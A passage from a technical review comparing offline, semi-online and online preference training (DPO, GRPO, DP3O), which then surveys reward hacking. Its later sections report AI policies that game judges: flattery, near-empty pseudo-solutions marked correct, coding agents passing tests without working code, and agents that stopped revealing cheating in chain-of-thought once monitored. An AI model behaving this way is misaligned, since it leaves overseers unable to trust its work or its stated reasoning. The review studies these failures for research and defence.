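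For mathematics, a program checked each final answer, and every DPO pair consisted of a random correct solution and a random incorrect one. Open-ended requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and DPO trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response to each request.

In the table, the mathematics columns show accuracy. The AlpacaEval column shows a length-corrected win rate, with GPT-4-1106 (a 2023 version of GPT-4) as the judge, and the Arena-Hard column shows a score based on GPT-4o's judgements.

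| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO ($s=\infty$) | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | not run | not run | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO ($s=1$) | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO ($s=1$) | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

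Offline DPO improved the model on every test, but every run with refreshed responses did better. On mathematics, responses up to 99 updates old were as useful as fresh ones. On AlpacaEval, an interval of 10 updates recovered 95% of the gap between offline and online DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online training performs about as well as online training, but the Arena-Hard results support this less well, because the same interval recovered only 39% of the gap.

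In the mathematics comparison, the semi-online and online DPO runs updated the reference model along with the generator, while the offline run kept the original. GRPO also kept the original, but with a KL weight of 0.001 instead of DPO's 0.1. Offline DPO was therefore held closest to the starting model, which may explain some of its deficit. Ackermann and colleagues found that updating the reference model alone raised their win rate by about eight points. The open-ended DPO runs don't have this problem, because they all kept the original reference model and used the same KL weight.

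The instability at $s=100$ on open-ended requests is also hard to attribute to old responses alone. The policy trained on the small prompt set more than three times between refreshes. The KL weight was ten times lower than in the mathematics runs, which let the policy move further from the reference model. The optimiser also used a much smaller epsilon, a constant that limits the size of updates when gradients are tiny. Lanchantin and colleagues found that raising epsilon prevented many sudden collapses in DPO training, so a run at $s=100$ with other settings might have worked.

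The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less than the age of the responses. DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval, and GRPO on Arena-Hard. Neither training DPO on every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution nor adding the GRPO loss to it made much difference.

### What the reward left out

Online and semi-online training on open-ended requests made responses longer. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, Athene-RM-8B, tending to score longer responses higher. They didn't change the reward to prevent this, but they used a length-corrected reward to choose which saved version of each policy to evaluate.

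On mathematics, responses could instead become shorter. Early in training, the model's shorter solutions were more often correct, so training on the preference pairs also favored short responses. With a fixed reference model, online DPO could collapse into very short answers and lose accuracy. Updating the reference model kept training stable, and responses then gradually grew longer.

Training only on open-ended requests also made the model worse at mathematics. Online DPO with Athene-RM-8B lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on both tasks together gave 57.3% on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard. Training in separate stages gave 54.7% on Math500 when open-ended requests came first and mathematics second, but 33.3% in the opposite order. Lanchantin and colleagues don't report mathematics scores for the offline model trained on open-ended requests, so the loss may come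 from the reward and not from online training.

They also don't say whether people or models labelled Athene-RM-8B's training data. Their experiment shows how the age of the responses affects training against a reward model, but it does not test a prompted judge.

### When fresh responses help most

Online training helps even when its reward model learned from the same preference pairs as the offline policy. This is puzzling because generating more responses adds no new information about what people prefer. But the reward model can apply what it learned to responses that the dataset doesn't contain.

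Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that the benefit of on-policy data depends on how likely the starting policy is to write good responses. In one test, the true reward favoured the shortest possible response, which the starting policy rarely wrote. In another, it favoured responses close to the dataset's average of 203 tokens, which the policy already wrote often. They trained with PPO, using each batch of responses for one to four updates before the policy generated new ones.

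Tajwar and colleagues found that training on more recently sampled responses made the policy learn faster when the reward favoured very short responses, but had little effect when it favoured responses of average length. The advantage grew when they also changed the preference data so that its response lengths no longer resembled the policy's.

Suppose the starting policy writes responses of 150 to 250 tokens and the best length is 20. A fixed dataset of its responses can show that 150 tokens is better than 250, but contains no comparisons near 20. An online policy that has moved to 100 tokens can generate responses of 80 and 120 tokens, have them scored, and move closer to 20. The reward model still has to score lengths it hasn't seen, which is easier if shorter is always better than if the preference reverses below some length.

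Zhao and colleagues describe a similar problem within a single response. Each token changes the text the model continues from, so a small early difference can lead to a partial response unlike any in the dataset. When the model is trained on its own responses, the training data includes what it writes after its own mistakes.

Tajwar and colleagues also tested Pythia 1.4B, a small open research model, on AlpacaFarm, a more realistic preference benchmark. Fresher responses again gave higher true reward, this time with REINFORCE and with a method that weights responses by their reward. Reusing a response for several updates did not always reduce performance. In the test that favoured very short responses, PPO did about as well with eight updates per response as with one, probably because of its clipping.

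Tajwar and colleagues separate the effect of training on fresh responses from the effect of using a loss that lowers the probability of bad ones. DPO and policy gradients use such a loss, but SFT on preferred responses does not. In their offline tests, policies trained with such a loss learned faster. The two kinds of loss differ much as the two directions of the KL divergence do. Minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi)$ penalises a policy for missing any response that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ would write, so the policy spreads probability across all of them. Minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ penalises probability on responses that $\pi^*$ would avoid, so the policy can concentrate on a few good ones. Tajwar and colleagues report that using fresh responses and lowering the probability of bad ones have complementary benefits. Offline DPO only lowers the probability of bad responses.

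Their account also fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that imitation could match preference training when the same strong model wrote the responses and judged them. Tajwar and colleagues point out that the responses the judge prefers are then already common in the training data. Online training should likewise add less if the judge mostly prefers what the policy already writes.

### Replaying an online run's data

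Online training also covers a wider range of responses than a typical fixed dataset. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether this coverage explains the performance gap. They trained policies of 770 million parameters on four tasks, including summarisation and helpful dialogue. In place of human judges, an 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the original pairs of responses and evaluated the final policies. The offline policy trained directly on those pairs, while the online policy trained on its own responses, labelled by a smaller preference model that had learned from the same pairs.

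Tang and colleagues trained both the offline and online policies with the IPO loss, which penalises the squared difference between a fixed target and the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. Online training did better than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and its best result was also higher on all four tasks. They tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline policy but only one configuration for the online policy, so the offline policy had more chances to do well.

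They then saved every pair from the online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, because the same starting weights receive the same updates. When the pairs were shuffled, most of the online advantage disappeared, even though the prompts, responses and labels were the same. Coverage alone therefore can't explain the gap on most of these tasks. Conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, were a possible exception, since training on the shuffled data came close to online performance.

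A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues' results at moderate intervals $s$. In a fully shuffled run of 4,000 updates, the average pair is about 1,300 updates out of place. The average response is 4.5 updates old with $s=10$ and about 50 with $s=100$. It is plausible that average delays of 50 updates or less are harmless and an average displacement of 1,300 is harmful, although the experiments used different models and losses.

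Training offline on better responses didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues took pairs of responses from the final online policy, labelled them with the large preference model and used them to train the starting policy offline. That policy improved only slightly, even though the responses were much better than its own and the labels came from the same model that judged the outcome. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory behind the loss fails here because it assumes that the dataset covers every possible response. Generating the offline data from a policy close to the starting one, which resembles the first stage of an online run, did help.

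Another possibility is that the online policy benefits from a preference model that ranks responses more accurately than an offline policy can. The smaller preference models classified about 70–90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. But policies with higher accuracy did not reliably write better responses. Online policies ranked the original pairs correctly less than half the time and still wrote better responses than offline policies, which ranked 60–70% correctly.

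The gap also persisted with larger policies and with a loss that doesn't contrast two responses, so the exact loss seems unlikely to be the main cause. Hu and colleagues proved that DPO-type losses have flaws. These flaws could make training on old responses more harmful, but they can't by themselves explain why Lanchantin and colleagues got different results from offline and online runs that used the same DPO loss.

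### A separate preference model

Iterative DPO often adds a separate model to label the new responses, while offline DPO learns preferences only through the policy. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) argues that this extra model explains much of the advantage usually credited to fresh responses.

Their main experiment uses a model based on Mistral 7B as the known true reward. This model labelled pairs of responses from Anthropic's dialogue data, and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy trained on them. The separate preference model started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model and learned from the same pairs, but had an output layer that produces a single score. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each using a third of the prompts and eight new responses per prompt. The same true reward determined which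 of these responses won.

The table rearranges the results to show both changes. The figures are average win rates.

| Preference signal | Original responses | New responses over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels or the policy's implicit reward | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| Separate preference model, hard labels | not given | 72.7% |
| Separate preference model, soft labels | 68.0% | 74.3% |

New responses raised the win rate by 3.5 points when the policy labelled them itself, and by another 5.9 points when the separate model labelled them instead. Soft labels from that model raised the win rate by 4.7 points even without new responses. Both changes therefore contribute to the gap, and neither alone accounts for all of it. With about 2,500 test prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of roughly one point, so the main differences are probably not due to chance in the test set. Results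 could vary more between repeated training runs.

Zhang and colleagues explain the advantage by the number of preferences each kind of model can represent. They prove that if a set $\mathcal F$ of possible preference functions contains the true one, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error of the best-fitting function after $n$ labelled pairs is at most

$$\frac{2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n},$$

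where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of functions in the set and the error is an average squared distance between predicted and true preference probabilities (the squared Hellinger distance). More possible functions make the bound looser. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, the preference model's output layer has about 2,000 parameters, compared with about 103 million in a language model's.

A looser upper bound doesn't prove that the actual error is larger, so Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on random labels. DPO memorised them almost perfectly, while the preference model stayed close to guessing. The test used only one learning rate and three passes through the data, so it shows which model memorises more readily in this setting but doesn't establish the most that either could learn. The result is still a reason to think that a policy might absorb a judge's mistakes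 that a separate preference model would average out.

### Distilling the preference model into offline training

Zhang and colleagues used this result to design an offline method, Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O). A preference model first learns from the dataset. It then gives each pair a probability $\hat p$ that the labelled winner is really better, and the policy trains towards the soft label

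$$q=(1-\alpha)\hat p+\alpha.$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ recovers ordinary DPO, and $\alpha=0$ relies entirely on the preference model. For the earlier pair with a margin of 0.5, an ordinary DPO label gives a push of 0.378 towards the labelled winner. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\hat p=0.7$, the soft label is 0.76 and the push falls to 0.138. If the preference model instead rates the label as probably wrong, with $\hat p=0.2$, the push becomes −0.262, which moves the policy towards the labelled loser.

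DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, 42% less than the 2.67 hours for iterative DPO. It reached 68.0%, nearly five points below iterative DPO's 72.7%, though Zhang and colleagues call the results comparable. In this experiment, DP3O closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. On the larger Mistral 7B, the researchers again report comparable performance, in about half the computing time.

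DP3O has a clearer advantage when labels are noisy. With 30% of the labels flipped at random, DP3O won 59.6% of comparisons, iterative DPO 54.4% and ordinary DPO 49.1%. With 45% flipped, DP3O won 39.9%, iterative DPO 11.3% and ordinary DPO 37.6%. At that noise level, iterative DPO won only 17% of the time against the model it started from. A scorer that chose responses at random should have left the policy near 50%, so the preference model must have become systematically wrong about the policy's responses. Using such a scorer to pick the best and worst of eight responses in each round would repeatedly train the policy in the wrong direction.

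### Which explanations can be true together

Fresh responses and a separate preference model are compatible explanations, and Zhang and colleagues' results support both. But a separate model can't explain why offline training did worse in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, because the same scorer labelled the offline and online responses. The offline run did worse even on mathematics, where the scorer was a program that compared answers with a reference.

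Tang and colleagues' shuffled data are also evidence that the preference model isn't the whole explanation. A separate preference model had labelled every pair in those data, yet offline training on them gained little. The experiments differed in two ways, however. Tang and colleagues' labels were hard, whereas DP3O uses probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also used the original responses, which may have been closer to what the starting policy would write than responses from the end of an online run.

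Tang and colleagues found that a trained policy's accuracy at ranking old pairs doesn't predict how well it writes. Zhang and colleagues varied the model that supplies the labels and found that more accurate ranking by that model led to a better policy. These findings are compatible because they concern the ranking accuracy of different models.

Broad coverage can matter, but it is not enough. A policy can learn little from a dataset with no good responses, and it may not learn much from one that ranks good responses wrongly. The simplest explanation that fits these experiments is that a policy learns best from reliable comparisons between responses it is currently likely to write. Online training provides such responses by design, but the reliability of the comparisons depends on the labeller.

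### Reasoning and agent tasks in 2026

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares methods at several model sizes on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. At 0.5 billion parameters, an online variant of GRPO scored 32.5%, slightly below the best offline methods, and cost 46 times as much. At 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for SFT, and made the largest gain of any method. The paper attributes the reversal to the larger model producing enough correct solutions to learn from.

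This matters because a group whose rewards are all equal gives GRPO no training signal. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones 34% of the time. At a success rate of 30%, this rises to 94%. Online training can therefore fail when the model is too weak for its prompts, and a stronger model may make the same method look better.

The differences between methods also depended on the task. They spanned 19.3 percentage points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, but only 0.47 points on average across three general reasoning benchmarks. The labels came from checkable answers, not from AI judges, so the size effect may not hold for judging essays or advice.

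For agents that carry out research in many steps, generating a new attempt for every update takes a lot of compute. *OffSeeker* (2026) argues for offline training on such tasks. A fine-tuned agent makes several attempts at each task, and a strong language model scores them for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gives up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. The agent is then trained on these pairs with DPO. Because the agent wrote the attempts itself, the data match its policy at the start of training, and an offline run that stays close to that policy might do only slightly worse than online training.

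### When the judges share a bias

Experiments with open-ended tasks often use one language model to train the policy and another to evaluate it. If both models favour the same irrelevant feature, the evaluation will count an increase in that feature as improvement. This can distort a comparison between offline and online training because one method may increase the feature more than the other.

Let $q$ be a response's quality as people would judge it, $f$ the amount of an irrelevant feature such as heavy formatting, and $b$ the extra weight that the evaluating judge gives this feature. On the log-odds scale, the measured advantage of online training is

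$$(q_{\text{online}}-q_{\text{offline}})+b\,(f_{\text{online}}-f_{\text{offline}}).$$

Suppose the two policies write equally good responses, but the training judge also favours the feature, and online training has raised it by one unit more than offline training has. If $b=1.5$, the evaluating judge prefers the online policy 82% of the time, although people would have no preference. This can happen even if the two judges are different models from different developers, as long as both favour the feature.

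This risk applies to Lanchantin and colleagues' results on open-ended tasks. Athene-RM-8B ranked the training responses and also helped choose which version of each policy to evaluate. The final judges were different models, but both were versions of GPT-4, so their agreement isn't strong independent evidence. AlpacaEval's length correction removes one likely shared bias but leaves others, such as tone.

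The mathematics results partly test whether shared bias explains the gap on open-ended tasks, because a program grades the answers and style doesn't affect the score. Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's gain on Math500, compared with 46% on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. If shared bias had created most of the open-ended gap, we might expect offline training to look much worse on those two benchmarks than on mathematics. The tasks and training settings differ too much to settle the question, but the results make it less likely that shared bias explains the whole gap.

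Tang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem in another way, by defining the large model's preferences as the truth. Using that model for both labels and evaluation is then correct within the experiment, but the experiment is less realistic. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, the true preferences and the preference model trained to learn them both follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which real judgements may not.

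Zhang and colleagues therefore ran another test in which a prompted Mistral 7B judge defined the true preferences. DP3O won 77.1% of comparisons with the starting policy when its labels came from the separate preference model, which predicted the judge's choices with 82.4% accuracy. When the labels came from a prompted 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy was only 52.2%, barely above chance, yet the trained policy won 70.4%. Gemma's probabilities may contain more information than its choices suggest, or the evaluation may reward some change that this training causes even with poor labels. A control policy trained on random labels would help distinguish these explanations.

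## Reward hacking under each variant

A policy can raise its score by writing better responses or by writing responses that the judge or reward model overrates. Training makes both more likely, because the weight update depends only on the score. Offline, closed-loop and online training differ in which errors the policy learns to exploit and how quickly.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Human labels are too expensive for measuring reward hacking in detail, because each point on a curve needs many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then used PPO,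 without a KL penalty, to train a GPT-3 policy against one of the smaller models, which they called the proxy.

The proxy's score kept rising during training, but the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation. They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$ and found that the gold score followed

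$$R(d)=d\,(a-c\log d).$$

The starting policy's score is zero. The coefficient $a$ reflects how much the policy gains per unit of distance, and $c$ how quickly that gain wears off. The slope of the curve is $a-c-c\log d$, so the peak is at

$$d^*=e^{a/c-1},\qquad R(d^*)=c\,d^*.$$

For example, if $a=0.5$ and $c=0.2$, the gold score peaks at $d=4.48$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, where it is 0.90 standard deviations above its starting value. By 64 nats it has fallen to 0.67, and by 148 nats the policy is no better than before training. For any positive $a$ and $c$, the score returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

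Larger proxies had about the same $a$ but a smaller $c$. In the illustration, lowering $c$ from 0.2 to 0.15 would move the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raise the gold score there from 0.90 to 1.55. More labels also helped, but the proxies learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but using 8,000 different comparisons did. The policy's size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

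Random error alone can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. When optimisation raises the proxy's score, the share of the increase that is real is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise has half the variance of the true reward, two thirds of the increase in the proxy's score is real. The true reward rises more slowly than the proxy's score, but it never falls. It falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy's responses become less like the labelled ones, as can happen when the model always scores longer responses higher. Gao and colleagues attribute the $c$ term mainly to errors of this second kind.

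Later experiments support the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted the formula to DPO and two similar losses, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The formula also has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't hold near the start of training.

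The gold model also makes mistakes. In one test, Gao and colleagues sampled many answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. The top answer out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge. In RLAIF, an AI judge takes the gold model's role, so these curves show what happens when a reward model copies its judge badly. They don't measure the harm from a judge that disagrees with people.

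### Offline training drifts towards unlabelled responses

Offline DPO doesn't score new responses during training, so the policy has no live reward to exploit, but it still over-optimises. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell for all three losses. When $\beta$ was low, most policies did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, so repeated examples can't explain the decline.

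IPO over-optimised less than the other two methods, and the 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised more than the larger ones. Gao and colleagues found that the policy's size hardly mattered but that a smaller reward model made over-optimisation worse. A policy trained with DPO is also its own implicit reward model, so these findings don't necessarily conflict.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which many policies can minimise. Suppose there are three possible responses to a prompt, and the reference model gives the first two equal probability. The dataset contains two labels, one that ranks the first response above the second and one that ranks it below. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy keeps these two responses equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore minimises the loss, but so does one that gives each of them almost nothing and writes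 the unlabelled third response nearly every time.

In a toy problem with a single labelled pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. Real datasets label a tiny fraction of possible responses, so probability can move to far more unlabelled ones. But a fall in the probability of the chosen response isn't always harmful. In the summary experiments, win rates first improved as that probability fell, then declined.

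The KL penalty should prevent such drift, since the DPO loss comes from an objective that contains one. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why its effect weakens. Near the start of training, where the margin $m$ between the two implicit rewards is close to zero, the loss on a pair is approximately

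$$-\log\sigma(m)\approx\log 2-\frac{m}{2}+\frac{m^2}{8}.$$

The middle term pushes the two responses apart, and the squared term slows the push as $m$ grows. If the current policy generated the pairs, the average gradient of the squared term points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence, so the squared term acts as a KL penalty. In offline training, the pairs come from the reference model or another source, so the squared term restrains the policy only on those old responses while the policy moves towards others.

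Nguyen and colleagues' remedy multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

with a cap to prevent extreme values. Ackermann and colleagues used the same kind of weight to retrain a reward model. Here it can tell apart two situations that ordinary DPO treats alike, such as the earlier pairs with log-ratios of +2 and −3 and of −2 and −7. Their weights are $e^{-1}=0.37$ and $e^{-9}=0.0001$, so the pair that the policy has nearly stopped writing hardly affects training any more.

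In tests on Llama-3.2-3B with $\beta=0.01$, most other versions of DPO reached their best win rate after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. The reweighted version's KL divergence levelled off at about 30 nats, and its win rate didn't decline. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the reweighted version's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO. The gain on AlpacaEval was smaller, from 5.8% to 6.3%, and a rival method with a stronger penalty reached 6.9%.

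Nguyen and colleagues describe the effect as automatic early stopping. As the policy moves away from the labelled responses, the weights on those responses shrink and training gradually stops. This avoids damage, but the policy can't learn which of its new responses are good without fresh labels, which closed-loop and online training provide.

### Closed-loop and online training exploit the judge

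When a judge labels the policy's own responses, training soon reduces the probability of bad responses that the judge rates poorly. The bad responses that remain are the ones the judge overrates.

Closed-loop training applies the judge's bias once per round. Suppose 10% of the policy's responses contain an irrelevant feature, and the judge's preference for it adds 1 to its log-odds each round. The share rises to 23% after one round, 45% after two and 69% after three. If the policy is also the judge, the share could rise faster.

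Online training continually searches for the judge's errors. Even a rare response can dominate the optimal policy if the judge overrates it enough. Suppose the reference model gives a type of empty answer once in 100,000 responses, and the judge scores it 1 point above everything else. With $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and produces it more than 99.9% of the time.

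Training can reach that point only if the policy writes such an answer. A closed-loop round with 7,000 responses has about a 7% chance of containing one. An online run of 2,000 updates with 256 responses each has a 99% chance, and each such answer that scores highly makes the policy more likely to write another in the same run. A closed-loop run could sample just as many responses, but the policy would learn from such an answer only when it trained on that round's pairs.

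Both online and offline training over-optimised in Tang and colleagues' comparison. Online training gave the model more opportunity to exploit the scorer, but the gain from labelling the model's current responses outweighed this. With a less accurate scorer, online training could do worse overall.

### Documented cases

Bai and colleagues found that their Constitutional AI models could be over-trained. Some became too harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, and others added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A comforting sentence fits almost any prompt about distress or harm, so it may have raised the harmlessness score whether or not it helped the user. They used AI labels for harmlessness and a frozen reward model, so either the AI judge or the reward model could have caused these behaviours.

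Longer answers are the most common symptom of reward hacking. Gao and colleagues mention that optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. The same thing happened in self-rewarding training and in Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length alone predicted DPO's implicit reward on new responses. Length was the best predictor in the smallest model. It was also a better predictor when the KL limit was tight, perhaps because a policy with little room to change learns the simplest feature first.

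Some policies have stopped attempting the task. In 2025, Yulai Zhao and colleagues described a run in which a language model judged whether the policy's answers matched a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens that began like a solution but didn't contain one, and the judge marked them correct. The researchers then trained a new judge on extra examples of such openings, labelled as wrong, and false approvals nearly disappeared.

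Checklists have similar weaknesses. Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a policy trained on checklist rewards quickly learned to satisfy particular criteria without really improving. In early responses with unusually high rewards, they found recurring patterns such as opening flattery and praise for the answer itself. They added a checklist penalising these patterns to later training, which became more stable. Moonshot gave Kimi K2's critic comparable rules, which forbid opening compliments and sentences explaining why the response is good. Moonshot also warned that its criteria might favour confident answers to ambiguous questions, so the rules may have given the policy a new way to exploit the reward.

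Programs that check results can be fooled as well. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper on reading models' written reasoning for signs of cheating, reports that as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning, agents found hacks that were more complex and harder to detect. On coding tasks, some agents got the tests to pass without writing a working program. Gao and colleagues had assumed that their GPT-3 policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for policies that could.

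### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty keeps the policy closer to text that the scorer can judge reliably, but doesn't make any score more accurate. When Gao and colleagues added the penalty, the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was the same as without it. Training settled at a shorter distance, much as if they had stopped it early. The proxy's score at that distance was higher than without the penalty, so the gap between apparent and real quality grew. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

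A tight KL limit made DPO's implicit reward depend more on length, which is another reason not to rely on the KL penalty alone. When Rafailov and colleagues added a direct penalty for length, the policy still over-optimised, possibly more than without it.

Early stopping keeps a version of the policy from before the decline. The main difficulty is choosing when to stop, because engineers can't tell from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between a policy's win rate and either its loss or its accuracy at ranking labelled pairs. They found a weak relation for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both. Engineers therefore have to sample new responses from several saved versions and have a person or another model compare them.

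### Several judges and a held-out judge

When several judges' scores are combined, a bad response earns a high reward only if enough of the judges overrate it. If each of three judges overrates 10% of bad responses, and their errors are independent, all three overrate the same bad response 0.1% of the time. If they all overrate the same responses, the figure remains 10%.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with groups of reward models. They scored each response by the group's lowest score, or by its average minus a penalty for disagreement. When they chose the best of many sampled responses, over-optimisation almost disappeared, even with a quarter of the labels flipped. With PPO, using a group of reward models reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

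In the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of reward models worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But even the more varied groups failed to prevent some hacks, because every member made the same mistake. AI judges from different developers may have this problem too, since many of them favour long or heavily formatted answers.

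A held-out judge scores samples of the policy's responses, but its scores don't count towards the reward. A widening gap between its scores and the training reward is a sign of reward hacking. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 this way to decide when to stop self-rewarding training. Because the policy never trains on the held-out scores, it can exploit the held-out judge only through errors that judge shares with the training judge, or through engineers using the scores to choose among saved versions of the policy. That choice is a mild form of optimisation, which becomes stronger as the number of versions grows.

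In Nguyen and colleagues' dialogue test, a reward model and GPT-4 ranked the same two policies in opposite order. With the reward model as judge, DPO with a length penalty had a win rate of 83.9%, compared with 81.8% for ordinary DPO. With GPT-4 as judge, the rates were 58.0% and 71.1%. The reward model may have failed to detect a real loss of quality, or GPT-4's scores may have favored longer answers. Only human comparisons could show which explanation is right.

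### Refreshed labels and checkable rewards

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses addresses the errors behind the $c$ term. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, the predicted gold score is

$$R_k(d)=d\,(a-c\log d+c\log k),$$

which is an improvement of $c\,d\log k$ over one long round. With the earlier coefficients and a total distance of 4.48, splitting training into two rounds would raise the gold score from 0.90 to 1.52. The $a$ term doesn't change, so refreshed labels aren't expected to recover the gains lost to random error.

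Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they expected it to fail when rounds became very short. In a later experiment by Wolf and colleagues, retraining kept gold scores positive at larger distances, which agrees with the direction of the prediction. The experiment didn't test the formula directly, because their most reliable method restarted the policy in every round, so the distances didn't accumulate across rounds.

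Refreshing the labels can't correct the judge's own errors. Checkable rewards can correct them on tasks such as mathematics, where a persuasive but wrong solution earns no reward. As with Kimi K2's critic, training on essays and advice benefits only if the correction carries over to those tasks.

In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, training on both tasks with checkable answers and open-ended requests led to higher scores in mathematics and on Arena-Hard than training on open-ended requests alone. But language models score Arena-Hard, so the result can't show whether the policy was exploiting judges less on open-ended requests. The checks also need care, since coding agents have passed tests without doing the work.

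### Keeping the reasoning away from the grader

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A judge could read this reasoning and penalise a policy that plans to cheat, but OpenAI advises against it in its guidelines for reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. They also advise developers to clean their training data and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test.

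In May, OpenAI explained in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that if the reward depends on the reasoning, a model may learn to write misleading reasoning because it scores well. This happened in the *CoT Monitoring* experiments, where the reward included a penalty for reasoning that revealed cheating. Moderate training improved the agents, but with more training they kept cheating at a significant rate and no longer revealed it in their reasoning.

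Hiding the reasoning from the judge therefore does little to stop a policy from exploiting it, and may make exploitation easier because the judge sees less evidence. But a separate monitor, whose findings don't enter the reward, can still use the reasoning to detect the exploitation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also says that a model is easier to monitor when it states its intention to cheat. Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't fully protect it from training pressure, since the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, and training on one can change the other.

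A policy may also exploit its judge without writing anything that reveals it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) train contrasting beliefs into a model to measure how far its behaviour depends on seeking reward. Such a test is useful because a policy that pursues the task and one that pursues only a high score can behave identically during training.

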